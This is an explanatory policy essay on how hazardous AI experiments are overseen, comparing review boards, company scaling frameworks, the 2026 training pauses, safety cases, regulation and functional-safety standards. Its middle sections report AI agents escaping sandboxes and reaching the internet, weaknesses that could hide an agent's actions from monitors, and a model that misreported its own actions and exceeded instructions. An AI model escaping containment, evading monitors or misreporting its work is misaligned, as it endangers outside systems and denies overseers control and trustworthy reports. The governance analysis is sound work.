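Most boards rely on researchers to bring them hazardous projects. In the 2022 survey of language-technology researchers by Kaffee and colleagues, 77% of respondents considered dual use somewhat or very important to their work. Yet the largest group, nearly 32%, took no steps to prevent misuse, and about 23% relied on choosing tasks they thought were hard to misuse. Only 37.5% felt positive about the support from their institutions.

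Only 48 of the 256 people who began the questionnaire finished it, and those who care about misuse were probably more likely to do so. One respondent commented, "Please don't ruin science." Respondents mostly thought about misuse when choosing a project or writing it up, and less often after submitting the paper. Kaffee and colleagues argue that harms are often easier to see once the model or dataset exists, so it would be better for a board to review a project more than once.

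The ICLR study provides newer evidence, though mostly about behaviour. Nishi and colleagues asked 25 authors for interviews, and only three agreed. One called peer review closer to a "coin flip" than a reason to change the research. Three people are too few to represent a field, but their answers, together with the 83% of papers that kept their methods, suggest that a board that could only persuade would change few projects.

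### Germany's committees for every discipline

Germany has the widest network of boards for dual-use research. The national academy of sciences, Leopoldina, and the German Research Foundation (DFG), the country's main research funder, set up a joint committee in 2015 to encourage and advise them. At least 122 local committees now serve more than 300 research institutions, according to Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert (2024), in *Scientific Freedom and Security Interests in Times of Geopolitical Polarisation*. These local committees cover every discipline, including law and the social sciences.

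The committees deal with "security-relevant" research, which someone could misuse to harm people, property, the environment or peaceful coexistence, among other things. Such research is "of concern" if the misuse could be direct and the damage significant. DFG and Leopoldina's *Leitfaden für die Arbeit der Kommissionen für Ethik sicherheitsrelevanter Forschung*, a guide for the committees, defines misuse as direct if it needs no substantial further steps. Members must consider the skills, equipment and time a wrongdoer would need. This test suits AI well because a trained model usually meets it more easily than a paper describing the same method.

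A committee can recommend a different research method, more careful selection of partners, better security, or a delay in publishing some results. It can also make a favourable opinion conditional on such changes. But the lead researchers remain responsible for deciding what to do. A negative opinion may still hurt them, because publishers and funders increasingly ask for such an assessment.

From 2016 to 2023, the committees considered at least 124 cases, about one per committee in eight years, and gave nine outright negative opinions. Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert conclude that research of concern is rare in universities. The low number could also mean that researchers do not recognise hazardous projects or prefer not to refer them. Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert also report that many committees are not yet an established part of their institutions and can lose the expertise they gain, which is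 unsurprising given how few cases each one considers.

The joint committee has so far addressed AI only in fairly general terms. Its co-chair, Lengauer (2022), listed tools for criminal hackers and mass surveillance as the dual-use risks of machine learning. The 2024 report mentions new misuse risks from generative AI, and the guide warns that combining AI with fields such as biotechnology could speed up the move from basic research to applications. Neither the guide's questions nor its suggested precautions are specific to training runs or sandboxes.

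The guide also rejects the idea behind a list of prohibited experiments. The joint committee considers universal "red lines" inappropriate and wants members to judge each project in its local circumstances. Members should consider whether similar information is already public and what harm might follow from not doing the research. These are sensible questions, but more than 100 committees working separately will probably answer them differently.

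### What an AI board would need

A board assessing the network project would need people who can judge whether the sandbox will hold. Stanford's panel drew on nine departments, including anthropology, medicine and philosophy. That mix is good for noticing harm to a minority group but not for finding a gap in a firewall. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute reports that many research ethics committees lack the expertise, training and resources to assess AI. Few universities could recruit enough specialists on their own. AI boards could each serve several institutions, as some German committees already do, which would also give each board enough cases to learn from.

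Boards should use the same short list to decide what they must review. It might include testing a model's attack skills without its usual safeguards, or fine-tuning a model on restricted pathogen data. A written standard should specify the minimum precautions for these projects, so that one board does not allow an internet connection that another would refuse. Boards could also publish anonymised decisions. Several researchers at Stanford asked for examples of past problems and good statements, and published decisions would help reviewers too.

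Stanford's panel usually takes one to two weeks, which seems a tolerable delay for a hazardous experiment. The 90 days allowed to the review body for DGOF research would be much harder to accept in a field where fine-tuning can take days. An approval given at the start can't cover everything, and yearly checks like Stanford's may come too late, since OpenAI's agents needed less than a day to escape again. An approval for the network project should therefore list the warning signs that require the group to stop, and the group should need the board's agreement to restart.

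The board also needs some independence from the people it reviews. At Stanford, panel members comment on their colleagues' proposals, and the first round of comments is anonymous to protect working relationships. The institute that chose the proposals also decides whether to follow the panel's advice. For the few projects on the mandatory list, at least some members should come from outside the university, and the funder should not be able to overrule a refusal. Applicants should have a right to see the board's reasons and to appeal, since reviewers can be wrong or biased.

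Even a board with all of these features would not cover most of the companies that develop frontier models. The Common Rule applies mainly to research that federal agencies conduct or support, and the reach of NIH's Guidelines depends on NIH funding. Stanford's panel relies on grants for its authority, and a company can avoid conference review by not submitting its work. The German system is for research institutions, although one industry association has named a contact person.

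Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies could make another resource conditional on review, such as permission to hire staff or interns. Computing time would be a better choice for AI, because whoever runs the cluster can refuse to start a job until a board has approved it. University computing centres could introduce this condition now. A company could too, but the managers who appoint its reviewers also want the model finished, so a refusal would have little effect unless those managers could not overrule it.

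## Who decides today whether an experiment at a frontier AI company goes ahead?

As of December 2026, the company's senior managers decide, mostly following rules that their own company wrote and can change. No authority in the United States or the European Union has to approve a frontier training run before it starts. Outside evaluators have recently gained access to some unreleased models, but the companies still choose whether to continue.

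### What triggers a company's rules

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a list of dangerous abilities and describe what the company will do if a model acquires one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since 8 July, has four thresholds. A model crosses one if it could:

- significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage;
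- replace the few leading experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons of this kind;
- plausibly carry out sabotage that made a global catastrophe more likely, because people relied on it heavily and gave it access to sensitive systems;
- automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams, especially in AI itself.

Under Anthropic's definition, a model crosses the last threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. For example, if developers normally triple both their computation and their efficiency each year, a combined 9-fold gain, then doubling the speed of progress would mean an 81-fold gain in one year. Someone would still have to judge what caused the gain. In February, Anthropic (2026) conceded that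 it was increasingly difficult to rule out that a model had crossed an earlier version of this threshold, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like.

Anthropic's policy does not automatically stop work when a model crosses a threshold. It sets out the company's own plans alongside stricter recommendations for the whole industry. For a model that crosses the automated research threshold, it recommends that the developer make a strong argument that its users, its staff and the model itself are all unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not promise to meet this standard unconditionally. It promises to delay development as needed if it has, or will soon have, such a model and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. In other circumstances it may pause but does not have to. Before February 2026, the policy committed Anthropic to making its own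 models acceptably safe whatever its competitors did.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the directors, must also approve if the decision depends heavily on comparisons with competitors. This check is useful because a company in a race will find it tempting to argue that others are doing the same thing.

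Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. If it finds that a model it has started using internally is significantly riskier than those it has already written about, it has 30 days from that finding to publish an analysis. The public may therefore learn of the risk after employees have started using the model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes an internal review before such use.

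OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of danger, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development (OpenAI, *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would be adequate. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but it must announce this and remain more protective than the competitor.

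The Critical level can therefore apply to an experiment already under way, while the High level mainly concerns what the experiment produces. Both levels apply only once the developer has found the ability in a model, whereas in biology the test is applied to the proposal. A critical review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, adds that the framework rarely specifies how certain the company must be that a safeguard works, and so "isn't much of a commitment".

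Neither company's framework names an experiment that the company will never run. The closest thing to a ban concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors. OpenAI opposes pursuing a fully autonomous version "unless and until it can be done safely", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. Anthropic similarly admits in its share prospectus that letting AI design the next generation without supervision would not be safe, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest*. Under both statements, the experiment could go ahead once somebody judges the supervision good enough. Protesters outside Anthropic's offices in November, including the former employee Jacob Coxon, wanted a complete ban.

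### The pauses of 2026

Both companies paused important work in 2026. Anthropic halted its cyber evaluations in July in direct response to the intrusions it had found, and the larger pauses described below also affected training.

| Company and date | What stopped | How long | What had to improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Security and monitoring of research systems |
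| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned frontier reinforcement-learning run | Open-ended; still on hold on 19 August | Safeguards and evidence of alignment, tested in smaller runs |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | Isolation from the internet, monitoring and shutdown systems |
| Anthropic, November | The start of pre-training for its next generation of models | At least six weeks, until January | Protection of model weights and standards for alignment |

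The August pauses were the first real test of the Critical level. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, a model still in development. It paused only some of the work on Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that some training and evaluations met the new security standards, while a significant number of other jobs had to wait until engineers moved them to better-protected systems. OpenAI judged containment job by job, much as a biosafety committee might.

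This was a reasonable way to avoid stopping harmless work, including safety research. It also left OpenAI to write the standard, decide which jobs met it and lift the pause. The model went on sale as GPT-6 Astra in September.

The next pause began after a model in training exploited a configuration error on 20 September and gained limited internet access, as OpenAI disclosed. To check its repairs, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out. They found previously unknown flaws that let them escape from sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI fixed these flaws and resumed training on 1 October. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could easily exploit without its monitors detecting them.

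Outsiders don't have enough evidence to agree with this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in an earlier pilot review, one of which could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had since patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. The company announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after training resumed.

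OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September. The model had been less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and more likely to go beyond its instructions. The decision was about the product, not the experiment that had produced it. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted in thezvi's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, reported that OpenAI hoped to put the same base model through further reinforcement learning.

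Anthropic's postponement in November is the only one in the table that came before pre-training began, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text and other data. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that chief executive Dario Amodei called the delay a precaution and denied that any incident or well-founded concern had prompted it. He might extend it if progress was unsatisfactory in January. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the Financial Times, had reported earlier in the month that Anthropic had activated part of its scaling policy. Amodei's explanation nevertheless suggests that the delay was voluntary.

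These pauses are good evidence that managers will sometimes accept a commercial cost, but weaker evidence that the written thresholds work. OpenAI's pauses followed break-ins, and Anthropic paused without any stated breach of a limit.

### A safety case before training continues

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run, even if no incident has occurred. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the run is acceptably safe in its particular setting.

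The fullest account of the procedure is in Chinese, by 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. It works roughly as follows:

1. The training team explains how it will discourage bad behaviour, contain the model and monitor it.
2. Another employee writes a dissent that looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate view of the risk. The team must reply.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
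4. During training, the run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent safety alert in time. If a new flaw undermines the safety case, the company must be ready to pause every affected run.
5. After a serious incident, the company investigates the cause and publishes its findings.

Suppose a team wants to train a model to find flaws in software, and argues in its safety case that the model cannot reach the internet. If the dissenting employee finds that the sandbox can still send requests to an outside server, the team has to block the connection or explain why it is harmless. Under OpenAI's older rules, the same team might have faced the hardest questions only when the finished model scored well on an attack test.

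The dissent and the individual vetoes are probably the best parts of the proposal. A single doubtful leader can stop a run without persuading the others. But all the leaders named work for the company, and their performance depends partly on training good models. To counter this, OpenAI would hold senior leaders accountable for safety in their performance reviews and give auditors and the board's safety committee access to the evidence. thezvi would extend the vetoes to the board and technical staff, and treat a model's attempt to cause harm as an incident even if a safeguard blocked it.

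OpenAI calls a full safety case an aspiration, partly because each increase in ability can bring unexpected behaviour. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the usual safety case as an argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. An engineer making that argument can generally examine the finished system, but a training team has to make it about a model that will change during the run. The team therefore needs to test copies of the model along the way and revise the argument.

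The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, while other rules cover internal and external use. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described reviews at those later stages too, and said that frontier models now train without live internet access. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that any research job in which a model acts as an agent now needs an approved safety justification, and that the company can stop the job centrally.

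By December, the two companies' rules applied at the following stages:

| Stage | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Managers may delay it, and must in some cases if Anthropic has a clear lead | A safety case before a frontier reinforcement-learning run |
| During training | Monitoring and sandboxes, with a similar duty to delay | Monitoring, automatic pauses and safeguards for Critical models |
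| Before internal use | An internal review | A safety review |
| Before release | A risk assessment and the planned safeguards | A safety review, with safeguards for High and Critical models |

OpenAI wants to add limits that all developers would share. Hours after Amodei published proposals for legislation on the pace of development, OpenAI's leaders suggested requiring companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model exceeds a set level of ability. To measure ability, OpenAI favours starting with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other tests. A model that always gave the correct next piece of text a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and a better model would score lower.

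Developers can measure perplexity throughout training, so the limit could apply before anyone tests the model for a particular dangerous skill. But OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that companies' figures are hard to compare and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. The limit would have some of the same problems as a compute threshold. The proposal also does not specify who would enforce the limits.

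### Letting outsiders in

In September, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators a place inside Anthropic, with access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Anthropic has since given six outside researchers that level of access to its systems and safety practices, according to The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026).

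OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. For example, six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months and examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that models do not do so in demanding tests, that they have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. A safety case for training could depend on these claims, so Apollo might find a fault before it causes an incident.

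thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that their access falls short of Altman's promise. OpenAI gives each group what it considers necessary for its assessment, rather than the access an employee would have. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also cannot publish something it learned only from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

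That last provision should make it harder to hide an awkward finding. But publishing a criticism after four months is very different from refusing permission to start a run. Evaluators would have more influence if a safety case needed their agreement, but they would also need enough time, staff and outside funding to risk annoying the company.

Anthropic's policy automatically requires an external review of a Risk Report only if a model has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public report omits important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review at other times. The trust must approve the reviewers, who cannot have a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to its staff. Reviewers get 30 days to comment, and their comments are not binding.

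### What public authorities can require

The European Commission has the strongest formal powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model and require its developer to reduce a serious risk. If necessary, it can restrict the model's availability or have it withdrawn from the EU market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

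Those duties apply to developers who put a model on the EU market, and they also cover work done during its development. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP threshold, which may be before training ends. But the developer does not have to ask for permission, and the Act exempts models that a company develops solely for scientific research. The Commission would have much less power over a dangerous model that never left the laboratory.

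California's law covers some internal use of models. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and send the state summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from using models internally. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. However, no state official reviews a proposed training run, and a developer that follows its published framework has largely complied with the law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with Californian and EU law, covers released models and only some internal use. OpenAI (2026) says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law.

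New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies mainly on disclosure. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident. These reports could help officials respond to an experiment that had gone wrong, but would not let them decide whether to begin one.

A court might have more power in a particular case. Florida's attorney general asked for an emergency order to stop OpenAI from developing ChatGPT until a third party had approved its safeguards. thezvi is not convinced that the lawsuit has merit and notes that some commentators expect free-speech objections. A court would also have to decide which training and research count as "developing ChatGPT".

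The White House accord of 29 September covers company practices more directly, but it is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies agreed on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. OpenAI says its agreements with the four evaluators are part of how it meets those commitments. The accord may therefore already have affected oversight of experiments, although the companies still choose the evaluators and negotiate the terms.

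### How this compares with biology

A frontier AI company can start an experiment without asking anyone outside the company, whereas a scientist who wants US federal money for potential DGOF research must have it reviewed before starting, under the policy of July 2026.

| Point | US policy on DGOF research | Frontier AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An outcome that the proposed work seeks or might produce | Mostly an ability found in a model, with earlier review of some training |
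| Reviewer | The institution, the funding agency and a government-wide body | Managers, safety staff and sometimes the board |
| Independence | Members of the institution's committee must have no conflicts of interest | Most reviewers are employees, and outside evaluators work by agreement |
| Power to stop | The government can refuse or withdraw its funding | Managers can stop the computation directly |
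| Publicity | The institution reports to the government, with little guarantee of public detail | Companies publish risk reports and some incident findings, with redactions |

The biggest advantage of oversight in biology over oversight at AI companies is independence. Biology's government-wide review body does not work for the scientist's employer, although it is new and had not yet proved itself in December. A company's safety committee may understand a training run better, but its members know how much the company could lose if they refuse to approve it.

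Companies can act faster than government agencies. A manager can stop a training run the same day, while an agency can only withdraw funding and may need other authorities to secure the laboratory's materials. Anthropic's regular reports are also more informative than the old federal review of dangerous pathogens, whose assessments the health department kept confidential. But a company that chooses what to disclose might omit an embarrassing near miss.

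The DGOF policy depends on federal funding, so copying it would leave most frontier training runs uncovered. Lawmakers would have to attach conditions to something else the companies need, such as access to large computing centres, or make the rules binding on everyone.

### Should the companies police themselves?

The practical case for self-regulation is that companies know their systems best and can adapt quickly. Anthropic revised its policy five times between February and July 2026. OpenAI began applying its training guidelines internally within weeks of a new escape, while a legislature might not have held its first hearing by then. Both companies accepted delays that no government had ordered.

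Anthropic also argues that a unilateral promise to stop could backfire, because if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one might lose its ability to do safety research. This could be true if its rivals were close behind and its safety work depended on having the newest models. But every leading company can make the same argument, and if they all believe it, none has to stop. A rule that applied to every company would address this better than an exception that each company applies to itself.

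Self-regulation also exposes outsiders to risks they have not agreed to. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. The security researcher Sean Heelan, quoted by thezvi, objects that OpenAI treats training as something that must happen and incidents as something to minimise. He would allow a run only if the company could guarantee not to interfere with other people's systems. An absolute guarantee may be impossible, but a company that cannot control its experiments should not decide alone how much risk outsiders must accept.

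Money makes the conflict harder to manage. Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of roughly $1.7 trillion. In *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) urges investors to test whether those with authority to pause a release would keep that authority after a missed revenue target. The six-week delay is encouraging, especially so soon after the listing. But the share price rose 8% around the announcement, so the delay does not show whether managers would stop when investors were unhappy.

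Companies can also change a rule they find inconvenient. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had completed one set of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. This was a sensible change because rushed tests may miss abilities, and Anthropic deserves credit for admitting the breach. But an independent regulator might have asked the company to add staff instead.

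Anthropic thinks it would probably be best in the long term for third parties to decide which developers must justify their systems' safety and whether their arguments are good enough. It also plans to release a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). OpenAI wants common standards partly so that cautious companies do not fall behind careless ones. Both positions support outside rules, though the companies may want a large part in writing them.

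An opinion article in The Korea Times proposes borrowing from the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which requires managers of American public companies to assess their financial controls and, in many cases, have an independent auditor check them. Similar audits could test whether a sandbox works and whether staff respond to alerts. They would make a company's safety case more believable, but even if every control worked, someone would still have to decide whether the experiment was worth doing.

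## Could standards bodies set such norms for safety-critical learned systems?

A standards body can discourage a technique even if it cannot forbid it. For example, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic systems that protect people from dangerous machinery and industrial plant. The standard lists one use of artificial intelligence as "not recommended" at all but the lowest of its four levels. Ignoring this advice is not a crime, but Lundteigen (2026) points out in the Norwegian textbook chapter *Functional Safety* that companies in many industries must show the authorities that their systems are safe or they can lose access to the market. Following the standard is a common way to do this.

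### Levels, targets and techniques

Suppose a factory press has to stop whenever a worker's hand crosses a beam of light. The manufacturer works out how badly the press could injure someone and how likely that would be without protection. It then gives the stopping function one of four safety integrity levels (SILs), which limit how often the function may fail. This limit takes one of two forms, depending on how often the function has to act.

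| Level | Chance of failing when needed, for equipment that rarely acts | Dangerous failures per hour, for equipment in frequent or constant use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10<sup>-2</sup> to 10<sup>-1</sup> | 10<sup>-6</sup> to 10<sup>-5</sup> |
| SIL 2 | 10<sup>-3</sup> to 10<sup>-2</sup> | 10<sup>-7</sup> to 10<sup>-6</sup> |
| SIL 3 | 10<sup>-4</sup> to 10<sup>-3</sup> | 10<sup>-8</sup> to 10<sup>-7</sup> |
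| SIL 4 | 10<sup>-5</sup> to 10<sup>-4</sup> | 10<sup>-9</sup> to 10<sup>-8</sup> |

The press needs a target for failures per hour because workers may cross the beam all day. For an emergency valve that closes once in ten years, the relevant measure is the chance that it will stick on that occasion.

Engineers can estimate from past failures how often a switch will wear out, but a programming mistake is there from the first day and does harm only when a particular input arrives. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the standard's next edition, states that such faults generally cannot be quantified. It still allows a manufacturer to claim to have met the safety target if it has met all the standard's requirements. For software, manufacturers can therefore rely on good technique instead of a measured failure rate.

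The standard's tables rate techniques at each SIL as highly recommended, recommended, not recommended or neutral. The 61508 Association's *CASS GUIDE 508 SW IEC61508 3 Software TOES v3.3* (2023), written for assessors, shows how the requirements increase with the SIL. At SIL 2, tests must run every statement in the program. At SIL 3 they must also follow every branch, and at SIL 4 they must cover every condition that a decision depends on. Developers of SIL 4 software must also use formal methods, which describe a design mathematically so that engineers can prove facts about it.

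A developer who wants to use a technique that is not recommended must justify it in the safety plan and get the assessor to agree. This allows for exceptional cases, and a developer who fails to persuade the assessor loses a certificate and perhaps customers, but is not fined. Some hazardous biology experiments similarly need permission after review.

### What the entry on AI discourages

The current software requirements, from IEC (2010), apply to any software in a safety-related system. Their table on software architecture rates "artificial intelligence – fault correction" as neutral at SIL 1 and not recommended at SIL 2 and above. Dynamic reconfiguration, in which a system rearranges itself while running, is also not recommended at SIL 2 and above.

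Engineers disagree about how much the AI entry covers. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) reads it as advice against AI in general, because AI can make software harder to understand, predict and test. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by an engineer at the chip company Analog Devices, takes the same view. Braband and Schäbe (2020) argue in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* that the entry covers only AI that responds to faults in the control system, and that using AI this way would make the system unpredictable. On this reading, the entry doesn't apply to a neural network that detects people on a railway track, because that is its normal function rather than a response to a fault.

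The standard's wording supports Braband and Schäbe. Its explanatory part describes AI as a "very efficient" aid to correcting faults, with rules that engineers might derive directly from the specification. This seems to describe the hand-written expert systems of an earlier period, not networks trained on large sets of photographs.

The narrow reading helps developers less than it seems to, because the other techniques in the tables assume that people wrote the software. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, observes that these techniques cannot deal with a "black box" whose workings nobody can analyse. For example, a neural network has hardly any branches, so a few tests could cover them all and reveal almost nothing about its mistakes. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) adds that a system that kept learning in use would be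 reconfiguring itself, which the second entry discourages.

The entry has had some influence on other industries. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* describes the standards derived from IEC 61508 as equally rigid about AI, and says the standards for nuclear plants and aircraft software also ban it at high levels. "Ban" is probably too strong for aircraft software. That standard requires developers to trace code back to written requirements, which nobody can do for the individual weights of a neural network. The separate standard for cars, ISO 26262, did not mention AI, and the Analog Devices engineer noticed that carmakers seemed to be using AI widely. This contrast is only weak evidence that standards affect the use of AI, because carmakers also had strong commercial reasons to adopt it.

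The railway industry plans to broaden its entry. iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* describes an amendment to the European standard for railway software in which the row for "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning" omits the words "fault correction". The drafters want to clarify that the table mainly covers safety functions and does not strictly apply to support tools. Apparently some developers had been unsure whether they could use AI even where a mistake would not endanger a train.

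### The third edition

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 was still current in December 2026. According to the record for the software part, IEC members finished voting on the final draft of its replacement on 13 November. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the new edition.

The February 2025 draft contains no detailed rules on AI and refers readers to outside guidance. It does introduce three "software technology classes", which come from ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report of 2024. India has adopted the report word for word as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The classes depend on whether engineers know how to show that a technology is safe:

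- Class I covers technology that engineers can develop and review under existing safety standards, such as a simple formula whose numbers they set by hand.
- Class II covers technology for which existing standards are not enough but additional methods can make up the difference.
- Class III covers technology for which no known methods would reduce the risk sufficiently.

A deep neural network is likely to belong in class II or III, although the ordinary program that runs it may belong in class I. The drafts of IEC 61508 differ in how they treat these classes. The draft software part, *BS EN IEC 61508-3 ED3*, names all three in the scope published by BSI, the British national standards body. The draft scope of the general part, also published by BSI, includes class II only if developers also meet the requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440, the successor to TR 5469, and does not mention class III.

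The condition for class II clearly improves on a single discouraging entry, because a developer would know what additional evidence to collect. But at least part of TS 22440 was unfinished in April 2026, when the comment period on its volume of worked examples closed and ISO/IEC still listed that volume as a project.

What will happen to the old entry is less clear. TR 5469 described that entry and the one on dynamic reconfiguration as under review for future editions, but the IEC's summary of changes to the software part mentions neither. The table could therefore keep its "not recommended" label even though the standard's scope would admit some learned systems.

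### Why testing alone cannot meet the targets

If nobody can inspect how a learned system works, the obvious alternative is to run it for a long time and count its failures. Suppose it fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for *T* hours without failing is

P(no failures) = e<sup>-λ*T*</sup>

To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below *p*, the developer needs a test so long that a system with rate *p* would have had only a 5% chance of passing:

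e<sup>-*pT*</sup> = 0.05, so *T* = ln(20)/*p* ≈ 3/*p*

For a failure rate of 10<sup>-8</sup> per hour, the upper limit for SIL 4, the test would take 3 × 10<sup>8</sup> hours, a figure Braband and Schäbe also give. For equipment that rarely acts, a similar calculation gives the number of times it must work correctly.

| Level | Failure-free hours, for constant use | Years for one machine running day and night | Failure-free demands, for rare use |
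|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 3 × 10<sup>5</sup> | 34 | 30 |
| SIL 2 | 3 × 10<sup>6</sup> | 340 | 300 |
| SIL 3 | 3 × 10<sup>7</sup> | 3,400 | 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 3 × 10<sup>8</sup> | 34,000 | 30,000 |

The required hours can be divided among many machines. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, they would reach the SIL 4 figure in about eight years if none had a dangerous failure. A single dangerous failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 × 10<sup>8</sup> hours. Collecting that many hours would require driving among people who had not agreed to take part in the test.

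Any change to the model weakens the claim, because the earlier hours tested a different system. Even a million cars driving an hour a day would log only a tenth of the required hours in a month. A company that retrained its model every month would never reach the required hours unless it could show that each new version was at least as safe as the last.

A simulator could present an emergency valve's controller with 30,000 emergencies in a day, which makes the last column of the table look much easier, but the calculation assumes that the simulated emergencies resemble real ones and occur in realistic proportions. A developer who failed to imagine one type of emergency would leave it out of the simulator too. Assessors at SIL 4 must look for statistical tests of this kind where appropriate, but the 61508 Association warns that demonstrating extremely high reliability with them is hard in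 practice.

Braband and Schäbe illustrate a related problem with four small data sets that the statistician Francis Anscombe published in 1973. All four have nearly the same averages and the same best-fitting straight line, but one follows a curve and another has one point far from the rest. A model's average test score can hide important differences in the same way. Some mistakes also matter far more than others. A car that fails to brake for a child may kill, which is much worse than annoying its driver by braking for a plastic bag.

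Braband and Schäbe propose treating a learned system as statistically predictable and allowing it part of the permitted failure rate. Suppose a braking function has a limit of 10<sup>-6</sup> dangerous failures per hour, and its designers allot 30% of that limit to the neural network. Testing alone would then require 10 million failure-free hours for the network. Because this is so hard to achieve, they conclude that assessors need to examine the model itself, so the difficulty of understanding it remains.

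*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) argues that fixed rules linking each safety integrity level (SIL) to a set of techniques will hardly work for machine learning. It recommends assurance cases instead, a broader term for the structured arguments OpenAI wants for training runs. The developer would choose measures suited to the system and argue that together they are sufficient. This is more realistic than requiring branch tests of a neural network, but the result depends more on the assessor's judgement.

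### How different sectors admit learned components

Carmakers' main guidance is ISO/PAS 8800, which builds on their existing safety standards. The developer starts from what could go wrong with the vehicle, works out what the learned component must do to prevent it, and checks that the training and test data match the conditions in which the car will drive. For a network that detects pedestrians, the developer might have to show that the data included enough people in the dark and in heavy rain. The developer uses this evidence in a safety argument, and the manufacturer continues to watch for problems after sale.

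In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance in 2024 on AI that assists a crew or works alongside it. The developer freezes the model before approval, so the agency knows what it is approving. Two industry bodies, SAE in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, have also been writing a joint standard for developing learned aircraft components.

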